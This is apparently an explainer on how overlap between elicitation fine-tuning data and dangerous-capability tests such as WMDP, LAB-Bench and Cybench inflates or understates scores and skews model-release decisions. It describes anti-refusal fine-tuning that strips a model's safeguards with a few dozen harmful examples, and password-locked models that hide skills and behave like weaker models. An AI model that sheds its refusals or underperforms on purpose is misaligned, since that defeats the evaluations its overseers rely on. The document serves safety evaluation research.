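# Contamination between elicitation training data and dangerous capability tests

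## What does fine-tuning a model for a danger test measure, and what is contamination?

A dangerous capability test is a set of questions or tasks that developers use to judge whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies run these tests before releasing a model and use the scores to help decide whether to release it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can then train it further. To estimate what the model could do after an attacker trained it, the developer has to do some of that training before release. The training material then covers the same subject as the test, and if the two share content, the model can score well without having become equally good at the underlying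 skill.

### What the released version hides

Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests before release, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer on a test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on long-form questions about biological threats. The released version scored 0.0, while human experts scored roughly 20%. After further training, the same model scored higher than the experts, so the original zero reflected only its refusals.

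Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a chosen set of examples, and it can remove a model's refusals with little data. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* with only 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the share of harmful requests it complies with by its accuracy on harmless questions from the same field. A model with 80% accuracy and 5% compliance scores 0.04. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 0.76, even though the model knows no more biology than before. In their experiments, the gap between the scores with and without refusals grew with the size of the model. Outsiders routinely remove refusals, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports hundreds of gpt-oss variants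 altered in this way.

A determined attacker could go further and teach the model more about the dangerous subject. Elicitation training is fine-tuning that imitates both steps, and it aims to bring out the highest capability a model can reach in a domain so that it can be tested. Anti-refusal training rewards the model for complying, while domain training uses material from the field being tested, such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI calls the version that imitates an attacker with access to the weights malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Wallace and colleagues assumed a fairly strong attacker with machine-learning expertise, subject data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

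How much each part adds depends on the field. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused even without anti-refusal training, so that training had little to add. This finding may be slightly overstated. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes several answers in which gpt-oss gave general advice on a hacking exercise but did not attempt it. The report calls these possible "soft refusals", which a count of outright refusals would miss.

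There is wide agreement in principle that a developer should test the model an attacker could produce. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to match the capabilities of potential misusers and to minimise under-elicitation (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Under-elicitation means measuring less capability than a realistic attacker could obtain from the same model.

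Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Meta released its Code World Model without this step, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but wrote that it intends to explore the method in future. The assumption is doubtful for open-weight models because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people without that skill to download.

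### One model, from training data to release decision

Take an imaginary open-weight model called Alder, whose developer is worried about biology. All of Alder's figures are invented.

The developer first chooses the training data: some harmful requests with compliant answers, then textbook questions, laboratory protocols and exercises in finding mistakes in those protocols. The developer then fine-tunes the model, saving copies at intervals, and chooses one copy to test on 200 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Alder as released gets 37% of them right. After anti-refusal training it gets 38%, a small change because the questions are harmless and the released model seldom refused them. After domain training it gets 46%.

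A score of 46% means little by itself, so the developer needs to compare it with something. One option is an expert baseline, the score that qualified people reach on the same questions; suppose it is 50%. Another is a risk threshold in the company's own safety policy. To reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology, for example, a model must give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. No test score translates directly into that threshold, so somebody has to judge whether the score suggests that the model meets it. The third option is to compare the model with those that attackers can already obtain, which gives the marginal risk, the risk that this release would add.

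The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers) and a red zone (suspend the release). Alder scores below the experts, and if it is also no better than its published rivals, its developer will probably publish the weights.

### Proxy tests

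Alder's test contained nothing dangerous, which is typical, because a test made of real weapons questions with correct answers would itself be a weapons manual. Test writers instead use a proxy test, made of harmless tasks that require skills or knowledge similar to those a harmful task requires. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, looked for questions whose content is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of hazardous knowledge.

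A simple question of this type might describe a student who spreads baker's yeast on nutrient plates, keeps the plates at 60 °C for two days and finds no colonies, and then ask which step the student should change. The answer is the temperature, because 60 °C kills the yeast, which grows well at about 30 °C. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) has similar questions, in which experts planted one error in a protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, and asked what explains the failed result. Knowing how to grow yeast is not dangerous, but a novice working with a dangerous organism would also have to work out why experiments failed, and the question tests that skill.

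Four kinds of test set come up repeatedly in this field:

- WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, holds 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*.
- LAB-Bench holds multiple-choice questions on practical biology research, including reading papers and figures, handling DNA sequences, planning cloning experiments and finding errors in protocols.
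- The Virology Capabilities Test asks for help with virology experiments that have gone wrong, and expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.
- Capture-the-flag (CTF) collections consist of security exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a secret string; *Cybench* (2024), a much-used one, has 40 professional-level tasks from past competitions.

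Li and colleagues were able to check whether WMDP's public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous ones. While writing the test, they removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models later scored about the same on those questions as on the public ones, both before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge. This supports WMDP as a measure of knowledge, but it does not show that a high-scoring model could put the knowledge to use. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that a low score suggests a model lacks what an attacker would need, but a high score does not establish that it is dangerous. Ho and Berg reach a similar view of biology tests in general. A low score is therefore the informative result, provided the developer really tried to get a high one.

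Several of these sets are also becoming too easy for the best models. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated by mid-2025, meaning that the best models scored near the maximum. In cybersecurity, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI agent that solved every CTF challenge from an earlier RAND study in under an hour each, for less than US$20 in total. If a model already scores near the maximum as released, elicitation training can raise its score only slightly.

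### Training, validation and held-out material

Developers divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers keep the validation set out of training, but use the model's scores on it to choose settings or decide when to stop training. They don't use the held-out test set for training or for any choice made during training.

The validation set has to be separate from the final test because choosing a model by its score is a weak form of fitting to the questions. If Alder's developer saves ten copies during training and keeps the one with the best score on the 200 questions, part of that copy's lead is luck that will not carry over to new questions. So the developer uses one set to pick the copy and another to measure the score it reports. Wallace and colleagues did this in cybersecurity. They trained on easier CTF challenges, used the score on Cybench to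 decide when to stop, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Whether a question set such as WMDP serves as a test or as training data depends on whether the developer has kept it aside.

### Contamination

Overlap is any content shared between training data and test items, whether it is an exact copy, a reworded question or a document from which both derive. Overlap can be harmless, and judging whether it is requires a distinction that NIST, the US standards institute, draws between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed list of items, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the items of that kind that could have been on the list. A release decision depends on generalized accuracy, because what attackers ask will not be limited to Alder's 200 questions.

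Contamination is overlap that raises a test score by more than it raises ability on new tasks of the same kind. If adding the overlapping material to the training data changes benchmark accuracy by ΔB and generalized accuracy by ΔG, the contamination is ΔB − ΔG when that difference is positive. Suppose that 20 of Alder's 200 test questions leak into the training data along with their answers. Without the leak, Alder would have answered 92 questions correctly (46%), including about 9 of those 20. With the leak, it gets all 20 right, and its total rises to 103 (51.5%). If the 20 answers don't help it answer other questions, ΔG is zero and the contamination is 5.5 percentage points. If the added material had raised both accuracies equally, the overlap would not count as contamination.

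*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines contamination more broadly, to include training data drawn from the same distribution as the test, so that two random halves of one benchmark contaminate each other. That rule is sensible for a public ranking of general-purpose models, because readers want to know how a model does without special preparation. It would rule out elicitation training altogether, because the developer is trying to measure how the model does with special preparation. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, uses the term "solution contamination" for a different problem, in which a model finds the answer during the test, for instance by looking up a published walkthrough of a CTF challenge. This also inflates scores, but the remedy is to control the model's internet access.

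In ordinary benchmarking, a developer can usually remove every training problem that resembles a test problem and lose little. If the test is school mathematics, plenty of other mathematics remains. In elicitation training, the developer wants data as close as possible to the dangerous skill, since that is what an attacker would collect. The test measures that same skill, so removing everything that resembles it would also remove much of the data the developer wants. In the earlier yeast example, a table of growth temperatures for common microbes, a standard yeast protocol and an exercise about bacteria left in an overheated incubator would all be good training for someone who wants to run experiments. All three also make the yeast question easier, and the table contains its answer. The developer can't tell from the list of training files whether a model that has studied the table has learned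 to diagnose failed cultures or has only learned one number.

The usual training statistics also don't show whether a model has improved or has absorbed test answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that training error falls and test accuracy rises in both cases. Some of the overlap may also predate the elicitation training. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), some publicly available base models, which have had no fine-tuning, wrote out complete test questions with their answers when shown other examples from the same benchmark.

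### A score too high and a score too low

Suppose a real attacker could bring Alder to 46% on new questions. With the leaked items, the developer measures 51.5%, concludes that the model is above the expert baseline of 50%, and withholds weights that belonged in the green zone. Researchers and companies that would have benefited then can't use the model. The developer can still reverse this mistake, because the weights are private and the test can be repeated with new questions. If the weights do become public and the inflated score stays on record, the next developer may measure marginal risk against Alder's score. A more dangerous model would then seem to add less risk than it does.

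Too much caution can cause the opposite error, a score that is too low. To be sure of avoiding contamination, the developer adopts a strict exclusion rule, the rule that decides which training material is too close to the test, and removes everything about growing microbes. Alder now scores 39%. An attacker has no reason to exclude that material and can still reach 46%. With experts at 50%, the difference would not change the decision. If the experts had averaged 44%, the developer would have published a model that an attacker could train to above expert level, and published weights cannot be recalled. Scores can also be too low for other reasons. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among the reasons their own study's results may be too low.

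Both errors can also occur in the same run. If the strict rule alone would lower Alder's score to 39%, but it misses the 20 leaked questions in a purchased dataset, the final score is about 45%. That is almost exactly right by accident, and the developer would have no reason to look for either error.

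## How does overlap with the test raise a score?

Overlap raises a score when it makes some test questions easier for the model. How much easier depends on how closely the training material resembles the question. A model that has seen the exact question only has to recall the answer, while one that has seen the question's source paper still has to connect the two, though it may also have learned something that helps elsewhere. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) distinguishes verbatim copies, paraphrases, source documents and later discussions of a benchmark because each inflates scores by a different mechanism and to a different degree.

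### Exact copies

Suppose Alder's training data contains the yeast question word for word, with its answer. The model can learn to associate this text with "temperature" without learning anything about yeast.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the scores fell back to the level of models that had never seen the test. The models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no competition mathematics, so they had to rely on recall to answer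 correctly. The same number of copies may raise a larger model's score more.

Recall of a long solution is also easily disrupted. When the researchers made the models' word choice more random, heavily contaminated models lost up to 97% of their score, while lightly contaminated ones lost about half. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP lacks this protection because the model only has to recall which option is right.

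A model can also store an answer without using it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, called storing an answer memorisation and using it exploitation, and measured the two separately. They trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test sentences from a task of rating how positive a sentence is. They measured memorisation as how much better the model filled in the missing label for sentences it had seen than for sentences it had not. They then fine-tuned the model on the task and measured exploitation as the difference in task accuracy between the same two groups. With 200 copies of the test sentences, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in a much larger body of Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than 1.

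Exploitation also varied by chance. When Magar and Schwartz repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were also among the three worst on unseen sentences. A developer who fine-tunes several times and keeps the run with the best score on a leaked test could therefore choose the model that relies most on recall.

### Paraphrases and translations

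A paraphrase of the yeast question might read: "Plates of *S. cerevisiae* showed no growth after 48 hours in an incubator set to 60 degrees. What went wrong?" The facts and the answer are the same, but a search for matching text would probably miss the paraphrase.

Much of the later work on paraphrases builds on experiments that Yang, Chiang and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They had a language model reword or translate every item in MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM-8K (school mathematics problems). They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama, both now several generations old, on the reworded and translated items. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on the original tests.

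| Test and model | Before | After training on exact items | After training on reworded items | After training on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 100 | 82.0 | 74.3 (Chinese) |
| MMLU, Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 100 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 100 | 67.7 | 45.7 (from Python to C) |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 100 | 81.1 | 48.2 (from Python to C) |
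| GSM-8K, Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 100 | 86.7 | not reported |
| GSM-8K, Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 100 | 95.3 | not reported |

The gain shrinks as the training text differs more from the original, but even training on solutions in another programming language added 12 or 13 points. A small open model trained on reworded answers scored higher on HumanEval than GPT-4, then the leading model, which scored 67.0.

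These results are closer to an upper limit than to the typical effect of accidental contamination. For MMLU, the models went through the reworded test 16 times during training. Every test item had a counterpart in the training data, so there were no untouched items for comparison, and the scores alone cannot show how much of the gain was recall.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed Llama 2 models that another group had fine-tuned on known leaks. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions, on paraphrases and on newly written equivalents. Models trained on the original questions did 18.7 points better on those than on the paraphrases, after a correction for differences in difficulty. A single pass through the leaked questions produced a gap of 6.2 points. Models trained on the paraphrases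 did 33.4 points better on the paraphrases than on the new questions, so a large part of what a model learns from a paraphrase does not help it answer other questions of the same type.

### The same solution with new details

An exercise about bacteria in an overheated incubator can have the same solution as the yeast question without sharing a sentence with it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such items soft contamination. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Paraphrases count as semantic duplicates, but only 10% of the confirmed pairs were simple paraphrases in the same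 language, while 63% had different problem statements that the same algorithm solves.

To see what a model learns from such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworked versions of one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark not used in the training.

MuSR contains murder mysteries that a program generates from a logical skeleton, and a reworked item is a new story built on the same skeleton. ZebraLogic contains grid puzzles, which the researchers reworked by shuffling the clues and swapping, for example, colours for shapes. MBPP contains beginners' Python problems, and its reworked items have different Python solutions. All scores below are percentages.

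| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Reworked items: trained half / other half | Related benchmark before and after training on reworked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 36.0 / 36.8 | 50.1 → 50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Training on exact copies of half the MBPP items raised the score by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other, as one would expect if the model had memorised the answers. On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including mysteries whose answers the model had never seen, so recall cannot explain the gain. The model had learned something about MuSR mysteries in general, but the gain did not show up on another set of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. They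 acknowledge that their evidence for the shallowness is weak, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the other detective stories and a modest improvement would have been hard to see.

The training examples contained worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. When a weaker model supplied the reasoning, the gains on MuSR were a few points smaller, so some of the improvement came from good explanations of how to solve this type of puzzle. An attacker could also buy or generate such explanations.

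The reworked Python problems raised HumanEval scores by almost 12 points, which looks more like a real gain in programming. The reworked grid puzzles did not improve any scores, and one heavier combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Similar subject matter was not enough either. Training on the non-duplicate passages from Olmo's own data that a similarity measure ranked closest to the test items did not produce gains like those on MuSR.

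A second experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with reworked MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items, to match their estimate of how often a typical MBPP problem has a duplicate in Olmo's data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* 125 mysteries than the same models trained without the duplicates. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because its score fell when it was trained without the duplicates. The two Qwen models improved even without the duplicates, and improved more with them.

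Duplicates made up 5% of the mixture, which would be a large share for a general training set. An elicitation dataset is small and focuses on the tested subject, so it could reach that share more easily. If Alder's developer buys a few thousand troubleshooting exercises, and some of them follow the same patterns as the test, the whole test may become easier even though no question has leaked.

Whether a gain like the one on MuSR counts as contamination depends on what "new tasks of the same kind" means. If it means other MuSR mysteries, the gain is a real improvement, not contamination. But most of the 20 points may be contamination if the phrase means detective reasoning in general. The broader meaning is the relevant one for a danger test, because an attacker does not need help with questions written in the style of LAB-Bench.

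### Random splits, shared sources and shared formats

A developer with one good benchmark and little other material may train on a random half of it and test on the rest. But benchmarks often contain very similar questions. An expert who has written a question about yeast plates at 60 °C may use the same protocol for one about yeast plates in a refrigerator, and a random split will often put one in the training half and the other in the test half. The model can then learn the test question's setting, vocabulary and likely answer from its training data.

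The same problem occurs in medical imaging, where official training and test sets can contain copies of the same scan. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) describes how to measure its effect on classifiers of brain tumours. Each model trains once on the official training set and is then scored on the official test set, on that set without the duplicates, and on an outside collection. The difference between the first two scores is how much the duplicates add. A difference near zero does not prove that the benchmark is sound, because the model might have classified the duplicated scans correctly anyway, and the remaining scans may still resemble the training set far more than scans from another hospital would.

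Shared source material is an even looser form of overlap, in which the training data contains the protocol or paper behind a question but not the question itself. Braun lists this as a separate kind of contamination but doesn't test it, and none of the training experiments above isolates it, so any estimate of how much it raises scores rests largely on reasoning.

Suppose that all 200 of Alder's questions come from 40 published protocols, and that the developer trains on those 40 because they are good teaching material. The model will learn many things that aren't on the test, some of them useful elsewhere. But an attacker's experiments may use any of thousands of protocols, and the model will have improved less on most of those than on the 40, so its test score rises by more than its ability does. If the developer had trained on nearly every protocol in the field, the model would have improved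 about as much on other questions as on the test questions, and including the 40 would have done no harm. Overlap inflates the score when the training data favours the test's sources over the rest of the field.

The loosest kind of overlap is a shared template or answer format. Hundreds of exercises that each contain one planted error in a protocol and five answer options could teach Alder to look for the number that seems out of place, even if none of them mentions a microbe. That habit would help on every test question built this way, but it would not help a novice whose experiment failed because a reagent had expired. Some practice with the format is legitimate, because a model that knows the answer but writes it in a form the grading program rejects would otherwise score too low.

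Prompt format can account for a large part of an apparent gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the base versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, did much worse on a mathematics test when the questions were in the official chat format. Further training seemed to improve one of these models greatly, but much of that improvement only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the chat format.

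### What reinforcement learning brings out

That study used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts at a problem and a program rewards those that reach the right answer. The training data need not contain a worked solution, so it is less obvious how a leak could raise the score.

Wu and colleagues investigated why Qwen2.5 improved on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random. They first checked whether the model had memorized the test. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It never did so on LiveMathBench, a newer test. Training with random rewards then noticeably raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, while a Llama model gained little or nothing. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement.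 Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain on MATH-500 must have come from what was already in the model, either stored answers or a better fit to the format.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the stored answers inside the same model. They copied internal activity, layer by layer, from the trained version into the original one and checked which layers brought back the right answers. The results suggested that retrieval of a memorised answer starts in layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly after training. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that this gain came from format.

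Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether later training on clean data can bring back the effect of earlier contamination. They continued the pre-training of four small models on 25 billion tokens (pieces of words) of text and included five copies of the GSM-8K and MBPP test items in the first 2 billion. By the end, these models scored about the same as models that had never seen the items. After both groups were trained further on clean data, the contaminated models again scored higher, in nearly every case by 2 to 4 points. A developer with clean elicitation data could therefore still get an inflated score if the model saw the test items during pre-training.

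The type of further training also made a difference. After ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also led on related tests that had not leaked, though by less. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked items were good practice material, partly because they were in exactly the format of the evaluation. The effect of fine-tuning may also reverse when the early leak is heavy. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, models that had trained on more than 10 copies of the test became worse at predicting its solutions after fine-tuning on legitimate training problems, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised.

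Reinforcement learning on test questions seems to inflate scores less than training a model to imitate worked answers, at least in short runs. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on test questions with worked answers, which raised its scores by an average of 8.8 points across six benchmarks. A short period of reinforcement learning on the questions produced no clear gain.

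Training on test items with reinforcement learning leaves traces in a model's behaviour. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, put half the items of two mathematics competitions into the training data and later asked the model for a second, different solution to each problem. The model tended to keep to the same line of reasoning on problems it had trained on. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which answers to familiar problems grow more alike while answers to new ones stay varied.

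The effect may be different in longer runs. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, word for word. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake. The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the increase, but there was no run without the leaked puzzles for comparison.

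### How much a leak adds to the total

The effect of a leak on the total score depends on how many items overlap and how much better the model does on them. Let c be the share of test items that overlap with the training data. If the test has N items, then cN overlap and (1 − c)N do not. The number of correct answers is the number of items in each group multiplied by the model's accuracy on that group. Adding the two products and dividing by N gives:

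measured score = (1 − c) × true accuracy + c × accuracy on overlapping items

Subtracting the true accuracy from both sides gives the inflation:

inflation = c × (accuracy on overlapping items − true accuracy)

Birch, another imaginary model, has a true accuracy of 45% on a test of 400 questions. Its developer will withhold the weights if it scores above 54%. A quarter of the questions overlap with Birch's training data, and it answers 90% of those correctly. It therefore gets 90 of the 100 overlapping questions and 135 of the other 300 right, for a total of 225 out of 400, or 56.25%. The overlap has added 11.25 percentage points and put Birch above the threshold. With the same accuracies, an overlap of 20% would have raised the score to 54%.

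These figures are invented but not extreme. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that 25% of HumanEval had leaked into GPT-4's training data. The models they trained on reworded test questions scored between 82% and 95% on MMLU and GSM-8K. By the same formula, a leak raises a score more when the model's true accuracy is lower. If Birch's true accuracy were 85%, a 25% overlap could add at most 3.75 points.

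The calculation assumes that the overlapping questions are no easier than the rest, which is often false. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the same is true of verbatim copies, because specialists write the hard items in controlled settings and fewer copies of them circulate.

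Suppose that, without any leak, Birch would have correctly answered 60% of the 100 overlapping questions and 40% of the other 300. Its true accuracy is still 45%. With the leak, it gets 90 of the overlapping questions and 120 of the others right, which makes 52.5% and keeps it under the threshold. The leak adds only 7.5 points because Birch would have answered many of the overlapping questions correctly anyway. A more serious error occurs if the developer tries to correct the score by deleting the overlapping questions. Birch scores 40% on the remaining 300, which is 5 points below its true accuracy and makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

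The formula also assumes that overlap doesn't affect the other questions. But on MuSR, accuracy on the untouched half rose by 10 points or more. If Birch improved by 10 points in the same way, and all questions were equally hard, it would answer 55% of the non-overlapping questions correctly and score 63.75% overall. Deleting the overlapping questions would then leave a score of 55%, still above the threshold. That score would be right only if Birch also gained the 10 points on the tasks an attacker would bring to it.

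## How can removing too much related data make a model look safer than it is?

Deleting overlapping material before training reduces contamination, but deleting too much can make the test score understate what an attacker could achieve. For Alder, a strict exclusion rule produced a score of 39%, although an attacker could still reach 46%. The size of this error depends on what attackers can use and what the model already knows.

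### What an attacker can train on

The case against strict exclusion rules has three premises:

1. An attacker can train on any public material, including the papers behind the test questions and the questions themselves.
2. An attacker knows what they are trying to do and can collect material about it.
3. Training on that material makes the model better at the task, and whatever a strict rule leaves behind is a poor substitute.

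If all three hold, a rule that removes what an attacker would use produces a score that is too low.

An attacker could obtain the material behind WMDP. Li and colleagues based its biology questions on a collection of papers from PubMed, the public database of biomedical research, which they share with people who register for it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models on 24,453 of these papers to see how much hazardous knowledge an attacker could restore. The training took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, according to the 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance*.

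Collecting the right papers costs more than training on them. Building WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They suggest that data may become a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power. The well-funded attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could probably afford to build such a collection, but a lone novice would probably need somebody else to publish the trained model.

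An attacker could also train on WMDP's questions, but would gain little, because memorizing the answers to a published quiz doesn't make a model more useful in a laboratory. The argument therefore supports training on the papers and protocols that teach the subject, but not on the test questions.

Attackers also know roughly what they want to do. Someone who wants to grow a particular microbe can search for papers about it. A novice may overlook the most useful paper and can't predict which step of an experiment will fail, but they can look for a paper after the failure and paste it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. Models that had seen very little hazardous biology in training did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker therefore doesn't have to find every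 useful paper before training begins. The 2025 version cautions that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool may not need the model much.

The third premise is harder to judge, because it depends on what the model already knows. If the model has the skill but doesn't show it, almost any training data may bring it out, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the excluded papers may be the only good source.

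### Can the developer aim too well?

A serious objection to training on the papers behind a test is that the developer has seen the test and can search for documents that answer its questions, whereas no attacker would choose documents for that purpose. The more closely the documents match the questions, the higher the score, so the developer may be measuring their own skill at finding the answers.

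Training Alder on the 40 protocols behind its test contaminates the score, but that score can still be a reasonable estimate of what an attacker would achieve on their own task. The definition of contamination compares how one trained model does on two sets of questions. An attacker with a different problem would train a different model on the protocols for that problem, and might gain just as much on it.

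The reply has two weaknesses, and both mean that training on the test's source papers makes the score too high. First, the developer has the answer key and can check that a paper contains the answer, while the attacker knows only the topic. Second, test writers often start from a published paper and write a question that it answers, so published papers are likely to cover a larger share of the test than of the problems that come up in a laboratory. Some of those problems depend on experience that nobody has written down.

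However, an attacker also has an advantage, because they can focus all their effort on one organism. A developer has to spread the training data across all the topics in WMDP's biology questions, which range from viral vectors to the history of bioterrorism.

### The same model under different exclusion rules

Cedar, a third imaginary model, answers 30 of 100 test questions correctly before elicitation training. Public papers contain the answers to 40 of the others, and the answers to the remaining 30 are unpublished. Cedar learns half of the answers in the papers if it trains on them, so an attacker who trains it on those papers raises its score to 30 + (40 × ½) = 50.

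| What the developer removes before training | Cedar's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so that the test questions and answers stay in | up to 100 |
| Only the test questions and copies of them | 50 |
| Every paper that bears on the test as well | 30 |

Suppose experts average 40 on this test. Under the strictest rule, the developer removes everything Cedar could have learned from, so training seems to add nothing and Cedar scores below the experts. The developer then publishes the weights, although an attacker could raise Cedar's score to 50.

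The example assumes that an attacker finds all the useful papers. An attacker who finds only a share h of them scores 30 + 20h. The strict rule then gives a score that is 20h points too low, while removing only the test questions gives one that is 20 − 20h points too high. The strict score is closer to the truth only if h is below one half. For example, an attacker who finds three-quarters of the papers scores 45, which is 15 points above the strict score and 5 points below the score from removing only the test questions.

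It also assumes that the papers left after a strict exclusion teach Cedar nothing useful. But reviews, textbooks and lecture notes repeat many of the facts in the excluded papers, so a rule that removes only a few papers may remove very little knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies of pretraining that filtering out an entire field of science can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, while filtering out a niche topic does not. Broad exclusion rules, such as a ban on all papers about growing microbes, are therefore the most likely to produce a misleadingly low score.

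### Hidden skills and missing knowledge

How much a strict rule for removing related data lowers the score depends on whether training has to uncover a skill the model already has or supply knowledge it lacks. Two sets of experiments, both on models that are small by today's standards, show how different these cases are.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied skills that a model has but doesn't display. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned the models without the password to recover the hidden skill. For programming and mathematics, which require long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 examples was not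 much better than training on 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a single-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

Training on one recognisable group of problems also restored performance on other groups, and could restore skills the researchers had locked with a different password, so the demonstrations did not have to match the test closely. In such a case, an exclusion rule would weaken elicitation only slightly, because the developer could remove everything close to the test and still bring out the skill by training on other data.

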